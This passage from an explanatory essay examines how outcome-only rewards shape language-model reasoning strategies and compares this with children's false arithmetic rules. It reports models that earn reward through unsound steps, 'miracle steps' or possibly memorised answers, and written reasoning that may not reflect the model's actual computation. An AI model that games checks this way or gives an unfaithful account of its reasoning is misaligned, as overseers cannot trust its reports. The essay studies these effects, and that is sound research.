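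The table suggests that the improvement depended on both strategy selection and better execution, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that selection was the main cause. If the mixed models had always chosen the right strategy but executed it only as well as the single-strategy models did before reinforcement learning, they would have scored about 70%. If they had executed both strategies as well as the trained models did but still chosen at random, they would have scored about 55%. They needed both changes to reach 95.7%. The backward-only models also rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion, which shows that success rates can change, contrary to Chen and colleagues' assumption that they stay fixed.

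Execution improved only when the training problems were harder than those in the fine-tuning data. After reinforcement learning on problems of two to five steps, the mixed models rose from 47% to 60% on the harder problems, while the models with one strategy got somewhat worse.

I think we can reconcile this with *Echo Chamber*. A model can solve grade-school word problems in code or in words, so it may gain little by switching between them, and settling on one format is a sensible response to the reward. But in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task, neither strategy works well on both kinds of problem. A language model's first few words depend on the problem it has just read, so reward can make forward reasoning more likely after one kind of question and less likely after the other.

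Even in this task, models may not always learn to switch. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried a learning rate five times as high with four combinations of other settings. With three of those combinations, the mixed model ended at 51% to 54%, about what a model with one strategy would get. It may have settled on a single strategy before learning when to use each one.

### A strategy can spread without being better

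A strategy may become more common because the training problems suit it. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made evaluation problems 50%, 75% or 90% of the training set, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. The model had learned the same rule each time but met different proportions of problems, so the high share in the last case doesn't show that reward made it prefer forward reasoning in general. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest this could also explain why backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step and corrects it, becomes more common after reinforcement learning.

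They also cite a more puzzling 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that training could amplify a model's existing habits even when the rewards were spurious. The simple picture of GRPO doesn't predict this for random rewards. If a coin toss decides which of our eight answers earn a reward, the scores for A and B both average zero over many problems, however often the model uses each method. So if training makes one method more common, either chance or some other part of the training procedure must favour it.

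If developers reward any answer that ends with a number in a box, right or wrong, they will strengthen whichever method usually ends that way. An increase in a kind of reasoning after training is therefore weak evidence that it helps the model find correct answers. Researchers also have to compare how often it and the alternatives succeed on the same problems.

### When long reasoning pays

Outcome reward usually doesn't depend on how much text a model writes. A correct answer of ten words earns the same reward as a correct answer of a thousand, so if writing more makes the model even slightly more likely to be correct, training will favour longer answers.

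In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied how outcome reward selects reasoning strategies, using a simple task. The model receives a string of 1s and −1s and has to find their product. In a short solution it states the product at once, and in a long one it writes the running product after each number. The short solution is extremely hard for a neural network to learn, but the long one is easy because each step depends only on the previous result and the next number.

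When a quarter of the training examples had long solutions, the model learned to write long, correct solutions a quarter of the time and to guess otherwise. If it always chose the most probable next token, it wrote only short guesses. After reinforcement learning on a modest number of examples, it wrote long solutions and answered correctly every time. Strings of 50 numbers were enough to produce this result.

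Tsilivis and colleagues explain the change most simply for an algorithm called STaR, in which the model generates solutions and then trains only on the correct ones. Long solutions are always right, while short ones are right half the time. If the model writes long solutions with probability *p*, their share of the correct solutions is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)/2] = 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

This becomes the new probability, so the odds of a long solution double every round. Starting from 10%, the probability rises to 18%, 31% and then 47%. Once it passes one third, the model writes long solutions even when it always picks the most probable token. A model that starts at 1% passes one third after six rounds. It avoids the slow start we saw with policy gradient because it retrains fully on the solutions it kept in each round, though each round may require a lot of training.

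The odds of writing a long solution double each round because long solutions succeed twice as often as short ones. If short solutions were right 90% of the time and long ones always, the odds would still grow by 11% per round. Without a penalty for length, the model would eventually write long solutions even where the extra length hardly helped.

The same pattern appeared when a 3-billion-parameter model learned grade-school mathematics from examples, only 5% of which included the reasoning. Reinforcement learning quickly made its answers longer and as accurate as those of a model fine-tuned on full reasoning. Accuracy and length then kept rising, and the later answers no longer resembled the examples. But when Tsilivis and colleagues started reinforcement learning too early in the product task, the answers could become longer without the model learning the task.

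*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that on easy puzzles Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. The extra reasoning looks wasted, and a reward with no penalty for length could have caused it. But the experiment didn't vary the reward, so we can't tell from it whether this was the cause.

Developers can charge for length. Suppose a short answer takes 100 tokens and a long one 2,000, and each 1,000 tokens cost .1 of a correct answer. These numbers are invented:

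| Problem | Short answer: accuracy, net reward | Long answer: accuracy, net reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90%, .89 | 95%, .75 |
| Hard | 20%, .19 | 80%, .60 |

Without a penalty for length, long answers would earn more reward on both easy and hard problems. With one, a model should learn to answer easy problems directly and reason at length about hard ones, provided it can tell from the question which is which. Lieder and Griffiths describe the same trade-off in how people choose strategies, but here developers set the penalty. If they set it too high, the model will give short answers to hard problems too. Tsilivis and colleagues also tried length penalties and found that their effect depended on how much training the model had already had.

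### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

A language model could write out one method but reach its answer by another, just as a child can misreport how she counted. Outcome reward does not require the text to describe the model's computation accurately.

In the product task, the model is always right when it writes out the steps and guesses when it doesn't, so the steps clearly help it reach the answer. Chen and colleagues also gave models the beginning of a solution that used a particular method and measured how often the models then answered correctly. Success depended on the method, so what a model has written affects what it does next. But a model that can answer an easy sum immediately can still write out steps it doesn't need, and the reward for the correct answer will reinforce those steps.

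Some models write a long thinking trace, followed by a tidier solution for the user. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) classified the steps in both. Evaluating made up 18.8% of the steps in the thinking traces but only 5.4% in the solutions, where remembering and applying together made up almost three quarters. Someone who read only the solution would badly underestimate how much checking the model had written down. However, the thinking trace might itself leave out or misdescribe what happened inside the model.

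Researchers can also look for the strategy inside the network. In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) used tasks such as sorting and finding a path through a grid, where they could identify the strategy from the written solution. They could also decode information about the strategy from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text, although the model has no separate variable for strategy. They then trained an adapted version with such a variable and found that the same value could produce the same strategy on different problems.

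If the strategy decoded from a model's hidden states differs from the one its text describes, researchers have a reason to distrust the text. But decoding a strategy doesn't prove that the model uses that information to reach its answer. A stronger test would be to change the hidden states, or a written step, and see whether the answer changes as expected. Altabaa and Lafferty didn't study models before and after reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether outcome reward makes written reasoning more or less accurate as a description.

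### People and models on the same tasks

A few studies have given people and models the same problems. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compares their choice of strategy most directly, using a coordination game in which players had to decide when to act. The researchers fitted six kinds of strategy to each game, from acting at random to updating beliefs about the partner by Bayes' rule. Waiting a constant time best described what people did with simple partners, while Bayesian strategies fitted better when partners were more complex. For language models, the same strategy tended to fit best whoever the partner was, usually a Bayesian one for larger models and acting at random for smaller ones.

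People therefore seemed to adapt their strategy to the partner more than models did. But a single Bayesian strategy can respond differently to different partners, so a large model that always uses it may be quite flexible. The better strategy for a simple partner might also be better only because it takes less computation, and a model that isn't penalized for extra computation benefits less from switching to it.

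On logic puzzles, each model usually defaulted to one preferred strategy, according to a manual analysis by Mondorf and Plank cited in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025). In that paper's own experiments, instructions could make a model use four different strategies, none of which was best throughout. So a model may be able to use a strategy that it seldom chooses on its own.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, found something similar on a larger scale. They analysed 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud, and compared the two groups directly on 30 problems that both had attempted. The models showed nearly all of the 28 elements of reasoning the researchers looked for, such as checking a step or working backwards, but differed from people in when they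 used them. The models most often began to build a solution before working out the problem's relevant features and constraints. In both groups, successful reasoning tended to start by identifying those features.

When people made mistakes, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on what they did or didn't know. The models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when their answers were wrong, which makes their mistakes harder to spot. Li and colleagues also gave models instructions based on the order of steps in successful reasoning. This raised the strongest models' accuracy on loosely defined problems by 9.7 percentage points, but made weaker models less accurate. The strongest models apparently had useful procedures that they didn't use unprompted. However, thinking aloud differs from writing a chain of thought, and people may leave out steps that a model has learned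 to write down.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), most models outscored people on decision tasks but used notably different strategies. In one task, the Iowa Gambling Task, players learn from wins and losses which of four decks of cards to choose. People chose the two good decks about equally often, while the models had different preferences between them.

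People also vary more from one another. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models choose which goals to pursue while they learned. People explored gradually and differed in what they chose, whereas most models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly. The task involved choosing goals rather than strategies. Repeated runs of one model also share the same training, so they resemble one person tested many times, and we should expect them to vary less than a group of people.

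Outcome reward may contribute to this sameness, since *Reaching Beyond the Mode* notes that training for correctness can leave most of a model's probability on a single output. But these comparisons used only finished models, which may have acquired their habits from the text they were first trained on or from fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would need to give the coordination game to the same model before and after reinforcement learning and check whether it became less likely to change its strategy depending on its partner.

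## Whether outcome reward gives a model new strategies

Reward only strengthens what a learner has already tried. A base language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so in principle it could try any strategy. It is therefore more useful to ask how often the base model would produce a strategy than whether it could.

Suppose the base model uses a strategy in one answer out of twenty, and the trained model uses it in nine out of ten. Reward has made an existing strategy more frequent. But if the base model would almost never use it, even in thousands of answers, training has for practical purposes produced a new strategy.

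### Giving a model many attempts

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it within 64 attempts and a 92% chance within 256. Training can therefore raise accuracy on a single attempt while lowering pass@k, as in this invented example with two problems:

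| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With enough attempts, lucky guesses can be mistaken for ability. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random will solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

The test can also make greater reliability look like a new strategy. Suppose a solution takes 20 familiar steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed 12% of the time. A researcher who gave the base model 1,024 attempts would probably conclude that the trained model had a new ability, although it had only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

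### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

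Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing rarely works because a program must pass every test.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small model, always choosing the most probable token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 sampled attempts. Short training mainly taught the model to format its answers properly, though longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

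A trained model can lose solutions that the base model had, even though outcome reward would make every correct solution more likely if samples were unlimited. A group of eight answers usually contains no example of a solution that appears 1% of the time, so training rarely rewards it. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that training on other problems meanwhile makes the model more likely to use its usual methods, until the rare solution disappears. To prevent this, Zhou trained normally only on problems that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts, and kept the model close to the base model on the rest. This improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO.

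In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring only the final answer is misleading. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model for every *k* up to 1,024.

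Outcome reward could well make sound reasoning more common. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30% of the time, and a fifth of the model's answers use sound reasoning. The average reward is then .42, so sound answers score above average and flawed ones below, even though nobody checks the reasoning. However, the hand-checked solutions suggest that base models often reason soundly when they succeed on hard problems. A model that reasons soundly more often also may not have learned a new way to reason.

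### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues' problems may have created little need for new strategies. Sun, Cao and colleagues (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025) cite an earlier experiment in which prolonged training helped a model solve letter puzzles that its base model did poorly on. But that model had trained on a large mixture of problems, so it was hard to tell what it had learned. The researchers therefore invented a small programming language, based on a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, that no model could have seen before.

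Sun and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model that solved none of their 100 test problems within 128 attempts. Ordinary training with GRPO also failed, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group fails. They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Partial credit alone soon stopped helping, but it improved the model enough that they could switch to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more training steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test. Its success rate then rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

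This result is strong evidence against the view that training can't take a model beyond what its base model does in a hundred or so attempts. But the result needed partial credit, a form of outcome feedback that provides much more information than pass or fail. Training also samples far more programs than the test does, about 346,000 over 450 steps of 768 each. A solution that turned up once in 10,000 programs would have only a 1.3% chance of appearing in 128 attempts at a problem, but would appear about 35 times in training.

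The trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills, but did poorly on problems that needed an unconventional solution. *OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer in mathematics. Models that had learned two skills separately usually failed on problems that required both, and their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of solution. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests training on the combined tasks, which also improved the separate skills.

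In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined solutions to see what the models had combined. The models had to make a target from given numbers, such as 36 from 3, 5 and 7. The solution (5 + 7) × 3 contains the smaller calculation 5 + 7, which a model can reuse elsewhere. After training, models reused such calculations in expressions with more numbers and in arrangements they had not seen. Pass@k alone would not have shown this, because it doesn't measure how a model reaches its answer.

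### Building shortcuts from single steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further by controlling everything the model had seen and checking every step it wrote. They invented a grammar of 20 letters, each of which can expand into one or more longer strings. For example, *a* expands into *qs*, *q* into *nd*, and *s* into *iq*. A contraction reverses one of these rules. They trained a small model from scratch on random chains in which each step applies one expansion or contraction to the previous result.

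They then gave the model long strings to contract to a single letter. It earned a reward if its steps were in the right format and ended at the correct letter, even if some of them broke the rules of the grammar. The model could write only 256 tokens. At difficulty level 1, a solution by single contractions fitted within this limit, but each higher level required one more contraction than the last. To solve those problems, the model had to take shortcuts, which might or might not be valid:

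| Rewrite | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| *nd* → *q* | Single contraction | Applies one rule |
| *nds* → *a* | Macro | Combines *nd* → *q* with *qs* → *a* |
| *ndiq* → *qs* | Parallel | Applies *nd* → *q* and *iq* → *s* at once |
| *ndiq* → *b* | Invalid | No series of contractions leads there |

The base model had rarely solved the harder problems, even with many attempts. The researchers tested it on 16 problems at each level:

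| Difficulty level | Solved within 64 attempts | Within 256 | Within 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4 and 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although its training had included only levels 1 to 3. Early in training, it mainly became better at single contractions. Macros started to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions spread later. By the end, most of the macros it wrote had appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was not relying on a new lucky shortcut each time.

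The token limit makes the base model's failure less surprising, because the model might have solved more of these problems by single contractions with longer answers. But the limit also makes the experiment a good test of strategy, because a model can't succeed at the higher levels just by doing single contractions more reliably.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which a model trains only on its successful answers. They used the same problems and the same groups of four answers as for GRPO. The model improved faster at first than with GRPO but then levelled off. It often tried shortcuts, but many were invalid.

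Unlike rejection fine-tuning, GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and both failures. GRPO makes the shortcut less likely because it is more common among the failures. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successes, including the one with the shortcut. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, which may be why rejection fine-tuning did well early on.

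The training data used before reinforcement learning also affected whether models developed shortcuts. The researchers could give contractions more weight than expansions in this data. If three expansions and one contraction were possible, the contraction had a 25% chance of being chosen with equal weights and a 57% chance with four times the weight. Models trained with more weight on contractions developed shortcuts earlier and used them more often during reinforcement learning, while models trained with low weights never reliably developed them.

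A higher weight also makes consecutive contractions more likely. To separate this effect from that of the total number of contractions, the researchers made data with as many contractions as one of the more successful versions but fewer in a row. Models trained on it developed few shortcuts, so they apparently needed to see consecutive contractions before they could learn to merge them.

A small model might just memorise useful strings, so the researchers repeated the experiment on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model. They replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and taught the model to simplify one operation at a time. It could then solve 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted the token limit, but it rarely solved the 160 harder circuits that did not, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 57 of those 160 within 16 attempts, using at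 least one valid shortcut each time.

The model successfully used two of these shortcuts on every test circuit where they applied, even though the variable names changed each time. It also used a related shortcut that training had never required on 7 of 9 circuits. But it never used a differently structured shortcut, which simplifies "(X and Y) or X" to X, on the 11 circuits where it would have worked. The model had learned operations it could apply to new variables, but not a general ability to find shortcuts.

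### When is a procedure new?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new reasoning patterns in their models, which is compatible with the grammar results because the two groups count different things as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues were looking for a different approach, such as backward reasoning in a model that knew only forward reasoning. They count getting better at chaining familiar steps as improving an existing strategy. Abdulsalam and colleagues count a shortcut as new even if it combines familiar steps. The simulated child in SCADS finds a similar shortcut when it shortens its way of adding by leaving out repeated counts.

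The models also had different starting points. The forward-only models had seen no backward solutions during fine-tuning, so they would have needed an entirely new approach. The grammar model had seen short chains of contractions and only had to merge steps it had already seen follow one another. When such chains were scarcer, it rarely found shortcuts either. The token limit also favored shortcuts. A fairer comparison would teach a forward-only model to undo single operations, then test whether reward leads it to combine these steps into backward solutions.

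Chess offers another controlled test, because researchers can check every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reward mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

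This helps explain why the models became more accurate on single attempts, while for the larger ones pass@16 barely changed. But 5% is not very rare. A model that chooses a move 4% of the time has a 93% chance of choosing it at least once in 64 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would count that move as already available. A correct move is also not a strategy, and the written continuations are better evidence of strategy. In those, trained models considered more alternatives than before but still struggled to look more than five moves ahead.

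More pretraining also made reinforcement learning more effective. Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles afterward, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a language model trained on mathematics.

### Supplying the missing strategies

Developers can give a model useful strategies it lacks, for example through distillation, in which the model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raised pass@k well above the base model's, whereas reinforcement learning did not.

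*rSIM* (Chen, Li and Niu, 2025) instead adds a small planner model that picks one of nine strategies at each step, such as breaking the problem into parts or checking the work so far. The main model then uses that strategy to write the next step. Both models earn rewards for correct answers, and the main model also earns a reward for following the planner's choice.

A model with half a billion parameters showed none of these strategies before training. When it was trained with GRPO and no planner, its reward rose to about .3 and then fell to zero. With a planner, it did about as well on competition mathematics as a model with 14 billion parameters. A different model, with one billion parameters, improved from 30.6% to 57% on the same problems when it trained with a planner of its own size. With an untrained planner three times as large, it scored 27.4%, so the planner had to learn when each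 strategy helped.

These results don't prove that training without a planner failed because the model lacked strategies. The reward rose before it collapsed, so the training may have been unstable. The planner also added a second trained model and extra rewards, either of which could have helped.

### Dropping steps, and grokking

Developers can also train a model to stop writing down steps. In one method, they fine-tune it on full solutions, delete the first step from each solution and train it again until it recovers its accuracy. They then delete the next step, and so on until only the answer is left. For 3 + 4 + 6 + 5, the model might at first write 7, 13 and 18. Once the 7 is deleted, it has to reach 13 without writing 7 first. The number of steps a model can skip is limited, because a network does only a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes.

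The grammar model also learned to write fewer steps, even though nobody deleted any from its examples. Its merged steps were still visible, so the researchers could check them. If a model writes only the answer, it may be carrying out the steps internally, or it may be remembering answers from the training problems, as people do according to instance theory. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving the model new problems, where remembered answers don't help.

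Networks can also change in the other direction, from memorising answers to using a general procedure, which researchers call grokking. Suppose a small network trains on half of the 9,409 possible sums in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. It may soon get every sum in that half right while still failing on the sums it hasn't seen. With enough further training, its accuracy on the unseen sums can rise to almost 100%, sometimes suddenly.

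A common explanation is that developers penalise large connection weights during training. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than encoding a procedure that produces them all, so the penalty gradually favours the procedure.

Sun and colleagues also call their model's sudden improvement "grokking", but their model had been failing the problems, not answering them from memory. A network that switches from memorized answers to a procedure already gets every training problem right before the switch, so an outcome reward on those problems would stay the same while its strategy changed.

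## Shortcuts learned when only the final answer is checked

A teacher who checks only final answers marks an answer correct whether the student reasoned soundly, guessed luckily or used a false rule that happens to fit the exercise. Guessing soon leads to wrong answers, but a false rule can keep giving correct ones for as long as the exercises fit it.

Suppose a girl practises 100 word problems that all contain the word "altogether". Ninety need addition, such as "Ana has 4 pencils and Tom has 3. How many do they have altogether?" The other ten need a different operation, such as "Three boxes hold 4 pencils each. How many pencils is that altogether?" If she adds the numbers whenever she sees "altogether", she gets 90 right. If she works out what is happening in each story, she misreads eight and gets 92 right. The table shows what happens when new problems use the word differently.

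| "Altogether" problems that need addition | Adding whenever she sees "altogether" | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the practice set) | 90% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |

During practice, reading the story gets her only two more correct answers per hundred problems than the keyword rule, and it takes longer. Say the rule takes 5 seconds, reading takes 20, and each second of her time is worth a hundredth of a correct answer. The rule is then worth .90 − .05 = .85 per problem, and reading is worth .92 − .20 = .72. If she chose sensibly based on results and time, she would settle on the keyword rule, even though it is false.

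A student who uses a false rule to decide when to add, and gets ninety of a hundred problems right, could learn from her ten mistakes that the rule is false, but she may blame them on carelessness. A teacher who asked her why she added could discover the rule from any of the hundred problems, including the ones she got right.

### False rules that pass the tests

The best-known real case is Benny, a twelve-year-old whom Stanley Erlwanger interviewed for a study published in 1973. Benny worked through a mathematics programme largely on his own. Staff marked his tests against an answer key, and he needed 80% to move on. His teacher thought he was doing well. But he turned fractions into decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and putting a decimal point in the sum, so both 4/11 and 11/4 became 1.5.

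A rule that fails on one problem in five still meets an 80% pass mark, so our keyword rule would have passed comfortably. Benny had also noticed that a correct answer could be marked wrong if its form differed from the one in the key, such as 2/4 instead of 1/2. He came to believe that doing mathematics meant finding whatever answer was in the key.

Many children who do well at school arithmetic answer word problems without checking whether the answer makes sense. In 1994, Verschaffel, De Corte and Lasure asked 75 ten- and eleven-year-olds questions such as how many one-metre planks a man can saw from four planks of 2.5 metres. Most multiplied and answered 10. The correct answer is 8, because each plank yields only two whole pieces. Only 17% of the responses to such problems took the real situation into account. In most school exercises, the answer from multiplying the two numbers would have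 been marked correct.

Some students exploit the marking itself. Baker, Corbett and colleagues reported in 2004 that some pupils "gamed" their mathematics software by trying one answer after another or by asking for hints until the program gave the answer away. Pupils who did this more often tended to learn less, although pupils already struggling may also have had more reason to do it. The software checked every step, not just the final answer, but it did not check how a pupil had found what she entered, so she could still guess her way through the steps.

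### Misleading regularities in textbooks

The exercises in real textbooks can be as lopsided as the "altogether" problems. Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler report in *Towards a Unified Theory of Rational Number Arithmetic* that only 1% of the fraction problems in the textbooks they discuss are multiplications with equal denominators, such as 3/5 × 1/5, while 29% are multiplications with unequal denominators, such as 3/5 × 1/4. The same procedure solves both kinds, but in one study children got 37% of the first kind right and 58% of the second.

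A common mistake when multiplying fractions is to keep the shared denominator, as in 2/5 × 1/5 = 2/5. Keeping it is correct in addition, where pupils often see equal denominators. A computer simulation called FARRA (Fraction Arithmetic Reflects Rules and Associations), published in 2017, reproduces this mistake and others. On 14 of 16 problems, its most common wrong answer was also the most common wrong answer among children.

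In *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals*, Braithwaite and Siegler extended FARRA into UMA, which also covers whole numbers and decimals. They trained 1,000 simulated children on 3,222 problems from a textbook series for grades one to six. Each simulated child has both correct and false rules. The researchers made each false rule by deleting either a step or a condition, such as "only when adding", from a correct rule.

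UMA learns from final answers alone. After each problem, it changes the link between every rule the child used and every feature of the problem by

Δ*w* = 1 − *err* · (0.5 + *d*),

where *err* is 0 if the final answer was right and 1 if it was wrong. The number *d* differs between children and shows how strongly they react to mistakes. A right answer therefore adds 1 to every link, whichever rules produced it. A wrong answer changes each link by 0.5 − *d*. In the simulations, *d* ran from 0.1 to 0.9, so for two fifths of the simulated children even a wrong answer strengthened the rules behind it, though less than a right one would have.

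Suppose one of these children gets 30 additions with equal denominators right by keeping the common denominator. She also gets 30 multiplications right by multiplying the denominators, but only one of them has equal denominators. She then meets 3/5 × 1/5, and UMA averages each rule's links to the features of this problem:

| Feature of 3/5 × 1/5 | Link to "multiply the denominators" | Link to "keep the common denominator" |
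|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 30 | 0 |
| Two fractions | 30 | 30 |
| Equal denominators | 1 | 30 |
| Average | 20.3 | 20.0 |

UMA chooses each rule with a probability proportional to e<sup>*gA*</sup>, where *A* is the rule's average and *g* is how strongly past experience guides the child. With *g* = .1, the highest value in the simulations, she picks the correct rule only 51% of the time. For 3/5 × 1/4, the correct rule averages 29.7 and the false one 10, so she picks the correct rule 88% of the time. (She could still use the false rule here by converting both fractions to twentieths and keeping the 20.) I made up her practice history, but it shows how a child can get every exercise right and still use a false rule on the next one.

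Children make similar mistakes with decimals, such as writing .4 × .2 = .8, with the decimal point where it would go in an addition. Braithwaite and colleagues asked 92 sixth and eighth graders to think aloud and found that most errors came from using a procedure that suits a different operation or type of number.

Many of these children knew enough to catch such mistakes. In an earlier study, sixth and eighth graders correctly judged 6 + 0.182 to be more than 6 in 95% of their answers, yet .38 is a common wrong answer to 6 + .32. Braithwaite and colleagues found that many children understood the principles when asked to explain a solution but didn't use them while calculating. They suggest that children use the principles in calculation mainly when they doubt their procedure, and a child has little reason to doubt a procedure whose answers are usually marked correct.

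### Marking, teaching and the choice of problems

None of these studies isolates the effect of marking only the answers. Benny's programme also gave him few chances to discuss his rules with a teacher. Verschaffel's pupils may have learned from their lessons that the story in an arithmetic problem serves only to supply the numbers. UMA starts with its false rules, so it can explain why marking only the answers fails to remove them, but it can't show whether such marking creates them.

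Choosing better problems can help even if the marking stays the same. If 15 of the simulated child's 30 multiplications had equal denominators and she got them all right, her chance of choosing the correct rule for 3/5 × 1/5 would rise from 51% to 62%. For 3/5 × 1/4, it would fall from 88% to 82%. Likewise, the "altogether" rule would get far fewer ticks if half the practice problems needed something other than addition.

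Researchers could separate these influences by teaching all pupils the same lesson, then giving half of them lopsided exercises and the other half a balanced set. Within each half, they would mark only the answers for some pupils and the working for others. If the type of marking has its own effect, pupils whose working was marked should do better on new problems than pupils who practised the same exercises but had only their answers marked.

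### Right answers with wrong steps in language models

Researchers can come closer to such an experiment with language models, because they control the training. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems. For process feedback, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. For outcome feedback, they showed it five worked examples and then trained it on its own solutions that ended in the right answer. They also tried imitation followed by outcome feedback. People then checked the steps in a sample of solutions with right answers.

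| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with at least one wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Five examples, then outcome feedback | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's solutions, then outcome feedback | 20.2% | 12.1% |

When trained with outcome feedback instead of imitation, the model got about as many answers right, but more of those answers had a wrong step behind them. The share was 19.8%, though the raters often disagreed. It would be 8% if both raters had to spot a mistake and 32% if only one did. Some mistakes also didn't affect the arithmetic. In one solution, the model multiplied the right numbers but wrote that there are "2 days in a day".

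The last row suggests that outcome feedback was not the whole cause. When the model had already imitated people's solutions, outcome feedback raised the share with a wrong step by only 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the difference between the first two rows may therefore come from how few good solutions the second model had seen.

A final-answer check still gives many steps the wrong credit. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by a model with 8 billion parameters. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong and would have earned a reward. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct and would have been penalised. Over many samples, rewards partly cancel out the penalties for correct steps, because such steps also appear in solutions with right answers.

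Wrong steps do more lasting harm when they reliably lead to right answers. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with outcome reward and sorted the solutions that reached right answers through unsound reasoning into six types. Sometimes the model tested a few cases and declared a rule true in general. Sometimes an invalid step happened to give the right number, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In a "miracle step", the model wrote confused reasoning and then suddenly produced the correct result.

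To see whether the model could reach the answers without reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it answer immediately and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers from the text it first trained on. If so, it would be recalling the answer at a miracle step instead of deriving it. But allowing 64 answers makes the test lenient, and they acknowledge that the link to memorisation is only a correlation.

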